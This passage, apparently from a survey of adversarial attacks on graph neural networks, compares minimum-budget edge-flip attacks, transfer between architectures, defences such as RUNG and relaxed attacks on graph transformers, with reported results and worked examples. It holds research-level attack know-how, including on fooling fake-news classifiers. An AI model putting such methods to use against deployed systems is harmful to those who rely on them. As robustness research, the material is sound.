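4. Turn each remaining fraction into a whole flip and run the model.
5. If the model misclassifies the target, save the flips if they are the fewest so far, and lower the budget by one flip or 10%, whichever is more. If the attack fails, raise the budget by the same rule.
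6. After the first success, continue with shrinking steps for up to 800 more rounds, but stop as soon as a single flip is enough.

Step 3 subtracts the (Δ+1)-th largest value from every entry and clips the results to [0, 1]. With a budget of one, the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) become (0.2, 0, 0). PGD's projection would give (0.6, 0.4, 0), because it limits the sum of the values, not the number of flips. MiBTack's rule keeps the number of whole flips in step 4 within the budget.

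Step 1 matters when there are many classes. For one node in Cora, the GCN gave the true class a probability of 0.857, the second most likely class 0.055 and the third 0.036. The small gap between the second and third is a weak guide to which class is easiest to reach, but a gradient search tends to keep moving towards the class it starts with.

### Average budgets and wasted flips

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes on each of four graphs. The next table gives the total number of flips they needed to make a GCN misclassify every target. The greedy version makes one flip at a time and stops when it succeeds.

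| Graph | Neighbours per node | Greedy version | MiBTack | MiBTack, per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.1 | 385 | 330 | 1.3 |
| CiteSeer | 3.5 | 484 | 444 | 1.8 |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 357 | 348 | 1.4 |
| PolBlogs | 27.4 | 2,038 | 1,961 | 7.8 |

The paper reports total flips, not the number each target needed, but the totals give a minimum for how many targets needed no more than one. On Cora, the attack used 330 flips on 250 targets. If each target counts for at least one flip, 80 flips remain, so at most 80 targets needed more than one, and one was enough for at least 170. The same reasoning gives at least 152 targets on PubMed and 56 on CiteSeer. Zhang and colleagues do not mention excluding nodes that the GCN misclassified before the attack, so these counts may include some.

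For comparison, they ran PGD and PR-BCD with a budget equal to the target's degree, and let Nettack and FGA add flips until they succeeded. SGC is the linear model that Nettack uses as its surrogate. These are the total flips for 250 targets:

| Graph | Model | PGD | PR-BCD | FGA | Nettack | MiBTack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | GCN | 742 | 770 | 357 | 354 | 348 |
| PubMed | SGC | 683 | 772 | 368 | 359 | 364 |
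| PubMed | APPNP | 720 | 744 | 529 | 514 | 527 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 7,112 | 7,105 | 2,038 | 2,011 | 1,961 |
| PolBlogs | SGC | 7,027 | 7,062 | 3,518 | 3,660 | 3,328 |
| PolBlogs | APPNP | 7,125 | 7,125 | 5,619 | 5,739 | 5,494 |

Against the GCN on PubMed, more than half of PR-BCD's flips were unnecessary, yet 1.6% of the targets were still correctly classified. PGD used slightly fewer flips and left 10.8% of them correctly classified. Against the GCN on PolBlogs, PR-BCD used 3.6 times as many flips as MiBTack. A fixed budget can give some targets too few flips and others more than they need. Against APPNP on PolBlogs, PGD left 39.6% of the targets correctly classified, although it used 30% more flips than MiBTack needed to make the model misclassify all of them.

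Most of the saving comes from stopping after the first success. Nettack and FGA also stop there, and against the GCN their totals were within 4% of MiBTack's on both graphs. Nettack needed fewer flips than MiBTack against SGC and APPNP on PubMed, so MiBTack does not always find the minimum, and its budgets are upper limits on the number of flips a node needs.

The number of flips needed also depends on the model. On PolBlogs, MiBTack needed an average of 7.8 flips per target against the GCN, 13.3 against SGC and 22.0 against APPNP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that APPNP depends less on the edges because it keeps mixing each node's own information back in.

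### Degree and the weight of a new neighbour

A one-layer model shows how the number of flips depends on degree. The target has four neighbours. It and all its neighbours score +1 for the true class, and every node the attacker links to it scores −1. If the model takes a plain average, the score after k insertions is

(5 − k) / (5 + k)

Five insertions bring it to exactly zero, so the attacker needs six, which give −1/11 = −0.09.

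A GCN divides each neighbour's contribution by √(d_u d_v), where d is the number of neighbours plus one. Suppose each old neighbour has degree 8, so d = 9, and each inserted node had one edge before the attack, so d = 3 afterwards. The target's own d is 5 + k, and its score is

1/(5 + k) + 4/√(9(5 + k)) − k/√(3(5 + k))

| Insertions | Target itself | Four old neighbours | Inserted nodes | Score |
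|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.796 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.544 | −0.236 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.504 | −0.436 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.471 | −0.612 | −0.016 |

Three insertions are now enough, because each new neighbour has √3 ≈ 1.7 times the weight of an old one. If the new neighbours were hubs with 99 links instead, the attacker would need 16 insertions.

If we ignore the target's own contribution, the two sides balance when k = n · √(d_new / d_old), where n is the target's degree. In this example, that is about 0.58 insertions per neighbour. A target with one neighbour of degree 8 needs two insertions and a target with 20 such neighbours needs 12, compared with 3 and 22 under plain averaging. Well-connected nodes are harder to attack with a fixed number of flips, but the difference is much smaller when the budget grows with the degree.

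Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency on Cora and CiteSeer, where MiBTack needed more flips for targets with higher degree. But many nodes needed fewer flips than half their number of neighbours. Real targets can be easier to attack than the one in the example because some of their neighbours already push the prediction towards another class, and because a second layer also brings in the new neighbour's own neighbours.

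The choice of training nodes also affects the number of flips needed. Miller and colleagues tried training on the nodes with the most links, as well as on the set that gives most other nodes a few labelled neighbours. With either choice, poisoning attacks often needed two to four times the budget they needed when the training set was a random 10% of nodes, mainly for influencer attacks.

On Cora, both choices gave the remaining nodes more than one labelled neighbour on average. Random selection needed about 25% of the nodes to achieve this. But adding more randomly selected training data did not reliably make the model harder to attack.

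### Which flips attacks choose

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) ran Nettack with one edge flip per target in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* They used three citation networks and two other graphs, FB100 and Snap. FB100 is a Facebook friendship network in which 53% of links join members of the same class. Snap is a sample of patent citations in which 13% of links join nodes of the same class. They drew three sets of 60 random targets per graph and examined the effective flips at targets that the surrogate had classified correctly.

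| Graph | Effective flips | Insertions | Links to another true class | Links to another predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CiteSeer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 51 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Only one of the 587 flips was a deletion. In the one-layer example, deletions alone could not succeed, because the target would still have its own score of +1 after losing all four neighbours. An insertion adds evidence for another class and also dilutes the existing support.

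Results for an attack that could only delete edges fit this explanation. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu and colleagues let GradArgmax delete two edges per target. It fooled fewer than 10% of targets on PolBlogs, where most nodes have many neighbours. On the citation networks, most of the targets it fooled had no edges left.

Attacks that flip multiple edges also tend to insert edges rather than delete them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) examined three attacks on three graphs and found more insertions than deletions. Most inserted edges joined nodes with different labels and dissimilar features, while most deleted edges had joined similar nodes with the same label. The attacks included Metattack, so these results partly concern poisoning. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) also reports that gradient attacks tend to add links between classes.

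Zhu, Jin and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear two-layer model on a homophilic graph, assuming that nodes near the target have equal degrees and the same mix of classes around them. A flip at the target then raises the attack loss only if it adds a link to another class or removes one to its own class. But many links between classes do little damage, so the choice among them matters. In Zhang and colleagues' results on PubMed, a baseline that added links to random nodes of the most likely wrong class used 1,386 flips against the GCN, four times as many as MiBTack.

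On heterophilic graphs, a link to a node of the same class can also harm the target, but in this model only if both nodes have many links. For example, with five classes, a target with ten neighbours and a new neighbour with 100, the link does harm only if fewer than 12% of each node's neighbours share its class. Nettack rarely meets this condition because it tends to select nodes with few links. Almost all the nodes it selected on FB100 and Snap had one or two links, and none had more than five. When it did select a node of the target's true class, the surrogate had already misclassified that node, and the attack exploited this error.

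### Measuring the noise of one edge

*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* combines class and degree into a single score for each possible insertion. For a target u and a candidate v, the link noise is

LN(u, v) = −Σ_c p_u(c) · log p_v(c) / √( (d_u + 1)(d_v + 1) )

The numerator is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN gives the two nodes. It is large when the surrogate confidently assigns v to a class other than u's. The denominator is the GCN's edge weight after the insertion, when both nodes have gained a neighbour. For a single target, d_u is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking.

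Suppose the surrogate is certain of the target's class. If we leave out the target's degree, a candidate with one link and a 1% probability of belonging to that class scores 4.61/√3 = 2.66. A hub with 99 links and the same probability scores 0.46, and a candidate with one link but a 20% probability scores 0.93.

The researchers built three evasion attacks that use this score. NGA inserts the Δ noisiest edges at once. NMA keeps the 5Δ noisiest candidates, then chooses one flip at a time, each time taking the edge that most lowers the true class's probability. NMAB keeps ten promising sequences of edges at each step instead of one. The researchers attacked 1,000 random test nodes per graph, with a budget equal to the target's degree, and averaged the results over five data splits. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a GCN.

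| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Time per target, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | 74.7 | 62.2 | 90.7 | 0.01 s |
| NMA | 93.6 | 93.4 | 98.0 | 1.4 s |
| NMAB | 96.8 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 7.3 s |
| Nettack | 90.4 | 83.4 | 96.8 | 30.9 s |
| FGA | 90.3 | 88.4 | 97.7 | 18.0 s |
| SGA | 85.4 | 66.9 | 96.0 | 0.3 s |

NGA's results show that an attacker can identify many of the damaging edges from class and degree alone, without testing their effect. NMA's lead over Nettack is less informative, because NMA used a GCN as its surrogate while Nettack used the linear model. Nettack beat both NMA and NMAB on Cora and PubMed when the target was SGC.

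NMAB's advantage over NMA is small, which suggests that greedy search usually does well with few flips. For one target in Cora, the researchers ranked combinations of up to three edges from a shortlist. The best pair contained the best single edge, and the best three contained the best pair. The best single edge lowered the true class's probability by 0.32, the best pair by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47, so the third edge added only 0.02.

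The edges that NMA chose had these properties:

| Graph | Average degree in the graph | Average degree of chosen nodes | Chosen from the second most likely class | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.08 | 1.66 | 31% | 99.9% |
| CiteSeer | 3.48 | 1.60 | 34% | 74.6% |
| PubMed | 4.50 | 1.15 | 89% | 99.6% |

The low degrees and high confidence partly result from NMA's design, because it considers only edges that score well on both. Nettack has no such shortlist, so the edges it selects on FB100 and Snap are better evidence of a preference for low degrees.

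About two-thirds of the chosen nodes on Cora and CiteSeer belonged to neither the target's class nor the class with the second-highest predicted probability. SGA is restricted to that second class, which may help explain its low success rate on CiteSeer. PubMed has only two wrong classes, so the restriction limits SGA less there.

### When the true class changes too

Replacing most of a node's neighbourhood may also change its true class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens on artificial graphs with two classes and about as many links per node as Cora. Because they designed the process that generated the graphs, they could compute each test node's most likely class before and after an attack that linked it to nodes of the other class. In the table's setting, features alone identify 68% of classes correctly,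 and features and links together identify 92%.

| Insertions | Nodes whose most likely class changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| The node's degree | 55.4% |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 99.4% |

The last row is the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack, which means many of the attack's reported successes may not be errors by the model.

The objection is much weaker for minimum budgets. A single insertion changed the most likely class of only 9% of nodes, and one flip was enough for most of MiBTack's targets on Cora. The one-layer example shows how a real error can occur. Four of the target's seven neighbours still belong to its class after three insertions, but the GCN gives the other three more total weight.

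A model can also require too many edge changes before its prediction changes. On Cora-ML, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues linked each target to nodes of one other class, choosing those with the most similar features. For targets that started with a single neighbour, the GCN typically kept its original prediction after more than ten added edges. By then nearly all the target's neighbours belonged to the other class, so its true class had probably changed. A high minimum budget can therefore mean that the model's prediction doesn't reflect evidence that it should.

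## Transfer across architectures

An attacker who cannot see the victim's parameters can compute flips on a separate source model and apply them to the victim. This often works. Nettack's flips, computed on a linear surrogate, also fooled retrained Column Network and DeepWalk models. But SepAttack's changes to binary features lost about half or more of their effect on most other architectures.

An attacker with full access to the victim could always choose the same flips, so the best possible attack on a victim is at least as strong as any transferred one. If transferred flips do more damage than flips computed on the victim, the search on the victim must have missed a stronger attack. A transfer result therefore depends on how similar the two models are and on how well the search worked on each.

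### Why the same flips affect models differently

Most graph neural networks combine a node's neighbours in a weighted sum or average. Adding a neighbour from another class therefore usually shifts the prediction in the same direction in all of them, which helps attacks transfer. The size of the shift depends on how the architecture scales weights by degree, how much weight it gives to the node itself, and whether it learns a separate weight for each neighbour.

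The one-layer example used above to count flips also illustrates transfer. The target and its four neighbours each score +1 for the true class, and every new neighbour scores −1. Against a GCN, the attacker needs to add three neighbours that each had one link before the attack. The table shows how these three insertions affect other simple models, and how many insertions of the same kind the attacker would need against each.

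| Model | Score after the GCN's three insertions | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | −0.02 | 3 |
| Plain average | +0.25 | 6 |
| GCN score with 10% of the target's own score mixed in | +0.09 | 4 |
| Attention that gives new neighbours half the weight of old ones | +0.54 | 11 |
| Attention that gives new neighbours twice the weight of old ones | −0.09 | 3 |

The plain average ignores degree, so the new neighbours lose the extra weight that a GCN gives to nodes with few links. The model that mixes in the target's own score is a simplified form of APPNP, and here a small amount of self-weighting defeats the attack. Attention can protect the target if the model has learned to give dissimilar neighbours little weight, or help the attacker if the new neighbours receive more weight than the old ones.

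The three insertions fail on some models partly because they only just fool the GCN. With six insertions, the same attack fools every model in the table except the one that halves the weight of new neighbours. An attack that continues after its first success, as Nettack does, should therefore transfer better than one that stops there, as MiBTack does. This is consistent with Geisler and colleagues' finding that cross-entropy flips from a GCN did more damage to a defended PPRGo model than tanh-margin flips did.

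Transfer can also work in only one direction. In the plain-average model, a new neighbour with 99 links is as useful to the attacker as one with a single link, so an attacker who uses that model as the source might link the target to six hubs. This fools the plain-average model, but the GCN's score stays at +0.31 because the GCN gives hubs little weight. Six neighbours with few links would have fooled both models.

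The evidence for these explanations is uneven. MiBTack needed far more flips against APPNP than against a GCN on PolBlogs, which supports the self-weighting explanation. But Zhang and colleagues computed the flips on each victim separately, so the result shows that APPNP is harder to fool and doesn't show that flips from a GCN transfer poorly to it. A direct test of attention or degree scaling would change only that component. Comparing a GCN with a GAT is not a direct test, because the two models also differ in their trained weights and often in their size.

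### A source-by-target experiment

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Security*, used each of five models as both source and victim: a GAT, GCNs with two, three and four layers, and a graph autoencoder (GAE), which learns node vectors that it can use to reconstruct the edges. The graphs were PubMed and reduced versions of Cora (2,485 nodes) and CiteSeer (2,110 nodes). The attacks included Metattack with a budget of 5% and Nettack with two flips per target.

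The experimenters retrained the victims on the changed graphs, so the results measure poisoning and are only indirect evidence about evasion.

The study's measure is the adversarial transferability rate:

ATR = ( Acc_transfer − Acc_specific ) / Acc_specific

Acc_transfer is the victim's accuracy under flips computed for another model, and Acc_specific is its accuracy under flips computed for the victim itself. If a victim keeps 77% accuracy under transferred flips and 70% under its own, the ATR is 0.10. Lower values indicate better transfer. A rate of zero means the two attacks are equally strong, and a negative rate means the transferred attack is stronger.

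Wu, Cui and colleagues found that transfer was asymmetric. Flips from the two-layer GCN transferred better than flips from the deeper GCNs, and the four-layer GCN was the most vulnerable of the three. Some of the rates were negative, meaning that flips computed for a shallower GCN sometimes damaged a deeper GCN more than flips computed for the deeper GCN itself.

Flips from the GCN transferred best and the GAT was the most vulnerable victim, while flips from the GAT did the least damage to the GCN. The study's later version, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, instead reports that flips from the GAT transferred best and that GAT and APPNP were the hardest to attack. Both versions report the finding about depth, but the ranking of architectures is sensitive to the details of the experiment.

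The definition of the ATR may account for some of this sensitivity, because the rate also depends on how well the dedicated attack worked. The following accuracies are invented to show the problem:

| Victim | Accuracy under its own attack | Accuracy under the other model's attack | ATR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70% | 74% | +0.06 |
| GAT | 80% | 78% | −0.03 |

The GAT stays more accurate than the GCN under both attacks, although it is the more vulnerable victim by ATR. Its ATR is low because the attack computed on it is weak. Something similar may have happened in the real experiment, since the GAT generally had the highest accuracy of the three architectures when Wu, Cui and colleagues ran the same attacks on them. Results from LR-BCD and EvA also show that PR-BCD misses good solutions on GATs.

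The same caution applies to depth. A four-layer GCN may have a low ATR because it is easy to fool with transferred flips, or because the search works poorly on deep models. Flips chosen on a four-layer model may also lie too far from a node to affect a two-layer model's prediction for it, which could contribute to the low ATR.

Wu, Cui and colleagues offer another explanation, based on decision boundaries. A small model has a simple boundary, and earlier work on adversarial examples had linked transfer to similar boundaries in the source and the victim. Their experiment varied depth and architecture but did not measure how closely two models' boundaries matched, so this explanation remains untested, as does the one based on reach.

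They recommend larger models for robustness when there is enough training data, but warn against very large models where transferred attacks are a concern. The evidence for the first recommendation is mixed. With two Nettack flips per target and the usual amount of training data, accuracy rose with depth on Cora and CiteSeer, but the two-layer GCN was the most accurate on PubMed.

### What a surrogate misses in a defended model

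Defences show more clearly how a change in the way a model combines neighbours can stop transfer. Hou and colleagues designed a defended network called RUNG, short for Robust Unbiased Aggregation, which multiplies the usual weight of each edge by

w = max( 0, 1/y − 1/γ )

Here y is the distance between the two linked nodes' vectors, each divided by the square root of its node's degree. The threshold γ is a setting of the model. With γ = 2, an edge's factor is 1.5 when y = 0.5, 0.5 when y = 1, and 0 when y ≥ 2. RUNG therefore ignores links between very different nodes. It recomputes the factors in every layer.

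An attacker who uses a GCN as the source tends to add links between very different nodes, because those links damage a GCN most. An adaptive attack, computed on RUNG itself, can take RUNG's threshold on these differences into account. Hou and colleagues found that the edges adaptive attacks added against RUNG joined nodes with only small differences. This is direct evidence that changing how a model weights edges changes which flips are useful to an attacker.

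Evasion attacks transferred to RUNG were weaker than the adaptive attack, whether the flips came from a two-layer GCN or any other model in the comparison. Even flips from a second RUNG model with different parameters were slightly weaker. Source and victim had the same architecture in that test, so the small drop in strength must come from the difference in parameters. The larger drops with other sources therefore have more to do with architecture.

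Geisler and colleagues' results show that testing Soft Median on Cora ML only with edge flips transferred from a GCN would have overestimated the model's accuracy under a 10% attack by at least 6 points.

The next table compares the accuracy of models, in percent, under attacks that do not depend on transfer. Hou and colleagues ran adaptive PGD attacks on Cora ML, with 10% of the nodes for training and 80% for testing. The global budget is a share of all edges, and the local budget is a share of the target's degree. GNNGuard is an older defence that reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes.

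| Model | No attack, global test | Global, 5% | Global, 10% | Global, 20% | Global, 40% | Local, 20% | Local, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 | 40.7 | 2.7 |
| APPNP | 86.3 | 75.8 | 69.7 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| GAT | 83.5 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 30.7 | 11.3 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 72.7 | 46.7 |
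| RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 75.3 | 70.7 |

GNNGuard was hardly more robust than the GCN, although it also gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours. This may stop flips chosen to fool a GCN, but it is not enough against an attacker who knows about the defence. RUNG did much better, particularly in local attacks. At the largest global budget, however, its accuracy was only about the same as the 65.0% of a network that does not use the edges. On CiteSeer, RUNG also did much better than the GCN, with 67.3% accuracy compared with 6.7% at a local budget of 100%.

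APPNP's self-weighting made little difference in the global attacks, where its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the GCN's at every budget, but it helped more in the local attacks. How the GAT compares with the GCN is less clear. It looks more robust under global attacks and the larger local budget, but less robust under the smaller local budget. On CiteSeer, a local budget of 20% reduced accuracy to 15.3% for the GAT and 44.7% for the GCN, while a budget of 200% reduced it to 9.3% for the GAT and 0% for the GCN.

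This flattening suggests that PGD made poor use of the larger budgets on the GAT. The results also varied greatly between data splits, by 17.5 points for the GAT at the 20% budget on CiteSeer. Under EvA's gradient-free search, the GAT was far more fragile than the GCN on Cora-ML, though in an inductive setting. Attention may therefore hinder the search for flips more than it protects the model.

### Attacking graph transformers

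Transfer is particularly tempting when the victim has no usable gradients. Graph transformers are an example. In the transformers considered here, every node can draw information from every other node, whether or not the two share an edge. Node i gives node j the attention weight

α_ij = exp(w_ij) / Σ_k exp(w_ik)

where the raw score w_ij comes from the two nodes' vectors. The edges do not appear in this formula. The model learns about them through positional encodings, which are extra numbers that describe a node's place in the graph, and through changes to the attention scores. Many of these additions work only for whole edges, so they give a gradient attack nothing to follow.

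Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks*, replace such parts with versions that accept fractional edges, and then run PR-BCD. They set three requirements for a relaxed model:

1. On any graph made of whole edges, it gives the same prediction as the original model.
2. Between such graphs, its prediction changes continuously. Kinks, like the one in a ReLU, are acceptable.
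3. It does not need much more memory or time than the original.

### Fractional degrees and distances in Graphormer

Graphormer, one of the transformers they attacked, stores a learned vector z for every possible degree and adds it to the features of each node with that degree. There is a vector for degree 2 and one for degree 3, but none for degree 2.3, which is the degree of a node with two links and a new edge of weight 0.3. The relaxation interpolates between the two nearest vectors:

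z(2.3) = 0.7 · z(2) + 0.3 · z(3)

If z(2) is (1.0, 0.2) and z(3) is (0.4, 0.8), the result is (0.82, 0.38). At a whole degree, one of the two weights is 1 and the other is 0, so the relaxed model matches the original. Between degrees 2 and 3, each unit of edge weight changes the vector by z(3) − z(2), which is (−0.6, 0.6) here. The attack can backpropagate this slope to the edges.

The slope changes abruptly at whole degrees. At a degree of exactly 2, the published formula uses the step from 2 to 3, even though a deletion would move the node towards degree 1. The first gradient can therefore be wrong for deletions on the clean graph, where all degrees are whole numbers. The error disappears once the degree falls slightly below 2, because the formula then uses z(1) and z(2).

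Graphormer also adds to the raw attention score of each pair of nodes a learned number that depends on the length of the shortest path between them. To extend this to fractional edges, Foth and colleagues give an edge of weight a the length 1/a. A whole edge then has length 1, a missing edge is infinitely long, and an unlikely edge is so long that it rarely affects the shortest path. For distances that are not whole numbers, they interpolate between the learned values as before.

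Suppose the attacker adds a direct edge between two nodes that are two hops apart. At weight 0.8, the edge has length 1.25, so the model uses 75% of the value for distance 1 and 25% of the value for distance 2. At weight 0.5, the edge has length 2 and is no shorter than the existing path. Below that, it has no effect on the distance, and the slope is zero. The relaxation is continuous, as the second requirement demands, but the distances alone don't indicate whether a weak new edge might be worth strengthening.

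### Random walks and eigenvectors

GRIT, another of the transformers, needs no relaxation. Its encodings are the probabilities that a random walk goes from one node to another in a given number of steps. They come from powers of D⁻¹A, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, and these can be computed with fractional edges without modification.

The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) is harder to attack. It computes attention separately for linked and unlinked pairs, with different parameters. The relaxation puts a fractional edge in both groups. An edge of weight 0.6 counts as 0.6 of an edge in the attention over linked pairs and as 0.4 of a missing edge in the attention over unlinked pairs.

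SAN's encodings use eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). Its eigenvectors act as coordinates for the nodes, and those with small eigenvalues vary slowly along the edges. Instead of differentiating the full computation, Foth and colleagues estimate how a small change δL in the Laplacian alters eigenvalue λ_i and eigenvector u_i:

δλ_i ≈ u_iᵀ δL u_i

δu_i ≈ Σ_{j≠i} u_j · ( u_jᵀ δL u_i ) / ( λ_i − λ_j )

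When two eigenvalues are close, the small denominator makes the corresponding term large. If they differ by 0.01, the formula multiplies the term by 100. If they are equal, the eigenvectors are not unique. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors, including the two diagonals. A tiny addition to one diagonal entry leaves only the two coordinate axes, so the eigenvectors can jump by 45 degrees. The remedy is to choose, among the possible eigenvectors of the clean graph, those that change smoothly under the given perturbation.

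These estimates are exact on the clean graph, where δL is zero, but only approximate on other graphs with whole edges, so this part of the relaxation does not strictly meet the first requirement. The approximation seems to make little difference in practice, since differentiating the eigenvectors directly gave attacks of about the same strength.

### Results on CLUSTER

Foth and colleagues tested node classification on CLUSTER, a collection of 12,000 artificial graphs with 117 nodes on average. Each graph has six clusters with one labelled node each, and the model must assign every other node to its cluster. The graphs are small because the memory and time needed by the transformers they tested grow with the square of the number of nodes. The larger graphs common in robustness studies are therefore impractical, so there are no directly comparable results on them.

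The global, white-box evasion attacks ran for 125 steps with the tanh margin on the first 50 test graphs, and were repeated with four random seeds. An average graph has about 6,800 node pairs and the block held 20,000, so the search could consider nearly all pairs at once. A budget of 1% allowed about 20 flips per graph. A random attack, used for comparison, tried one set of random flips for each of the adaptive attack's model evaluations and kept the most damaging set.

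The table gives accuracy in percent at a 1% budget. The second column lists the parts of the model through which the attack computed gradients. In the last column, the attacker could not change the edges of the six labelled nodes.

| Model | Gradients through | All edges allowed | Labelled nodes protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer (clean: 77.9) | degree and distance | 52.6 | 60.0 |
| | degree only | 46.8 | 68.5 |
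| | distance only | 50.8 | 60.7 |
| | none (random flips) | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| GRIT (clean: 79.0) | random walks and degree | 44.1 | 65.3 |
| | random walks only | 46.3 | 65.7 |
| | degree only | 49.5 | 66.5 |
| | none (random flips) | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| SAN (clean: 76.1) | attention and Laplacian | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| | attention only | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| | Laplacian only | 57.1 | 67.2 |
| | none (random flips) | 65.7 | 68.9 |

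Every relaxation led to stronger attacks than random flips, but more complete gradients did not always help. With all edges allowed, the attack on Graphormer was almost 6 points stronger when it used the degree relaxation alone than when it also used the distance relaxation. The attack with both relaxations could have chosen the same flips, so its search must have missed them. Foth and colleagues suggest trying the relaxations separately and together, and keeping the strongest result.

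Protecting the labelled nodes made the attacks much weaker. The model can distinguish the clusters only by these six nodes, so a few flips at one of them can affect the predictions for a whole cluster of about 20 nodes. For Graphormer, the degree relaxation went from the most effective option to barely better than random flips, which suggests that the relaxation's gradients had mainly guided the attack to the labelled nodes.

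The models, including the GCN, differed little in robustness on CLUSTER. Flips transferred well between them and were sometimes stronger than adaptive ones. Foth and colleagues suspect that the same kinds of flips work on every model because the task is so simple, and that adaptive attacks sometimes did worse because optimizing flips against the transformers was harder. Their results do not show whether transformers or networks like the GCN are more robust in general.

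Two other datasets support the view that CLUSTER is a special case. In both, the model classifies whole retweet graphs as real or fake news, and the attacker connects users from other graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent before the attack, under random changes, and under the strongest adaptive variant, with a 10% budget.

| Model | Political news | Celebrity news |
|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 92.0, 85.0, 66.5 | 98.0, 61.5, 38.0 |
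| GRIT | 98.0, 76.0, 34.5 | 84.0, 82.0, 73.5 |
| SAN | 86.0, 86.0, 77.0 | 98.0, 87.5, 89.5 |

Here the models differ widely, and their ranking changes between the two datasets. On celebrity news, random changes did slightly more damage to SAN than the adaptive attack did, so SAN's high accuracy is weak evidence of robustness.

### Attackers who cannot test their flips

An expanded version of the study, *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, adds two more transformers, GPS and Polynormer, and shows that even among transformers, transfer depends on the model used to generate the flips. Depending on the dataset, flips from Graphormer and GRIT transferred well, while flips from GPS did little damage to Graphormer.

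In these experiments, the strongest transferred attack is chosen from up to eight, each computed on a different source model. Foth and colleagues recommend it as a quick first test for developers to run before designing an adaptive attack for a new architecture. A developer can try all eight on the victim model and keep the strongest, but an attacker who cannot query the victim has to choose one source in advance. The best-of-eight figures therefore overstate how well such an attacker can expect to do.

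Nettack is closer to that situation, because it uses a single surrogate and never uses the victim model. Foth and colleagues compared it with their adaptive attacks on single nodes in CLUSTER. Both kinds of attack could change edges involving at least one of the target's direct neighbours. With an average of 4 or 10 flips, at most half the target's number of neighbours, the adaptive attacks were much stronger on all the transformers. With 18 or 28 flips, they remained stronger on GRIT and GPS, but Nettack did well against SAN and Polynormer.

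Access to the victim thus mattered most when the attacker had few flips. With more flips, an attack can succeed even if some of them work only on the surrogate. Flips transfer unusually well between models on CLUSTER, which helps Nettack, so Nettack's disadvantage may be larger on other graphs.
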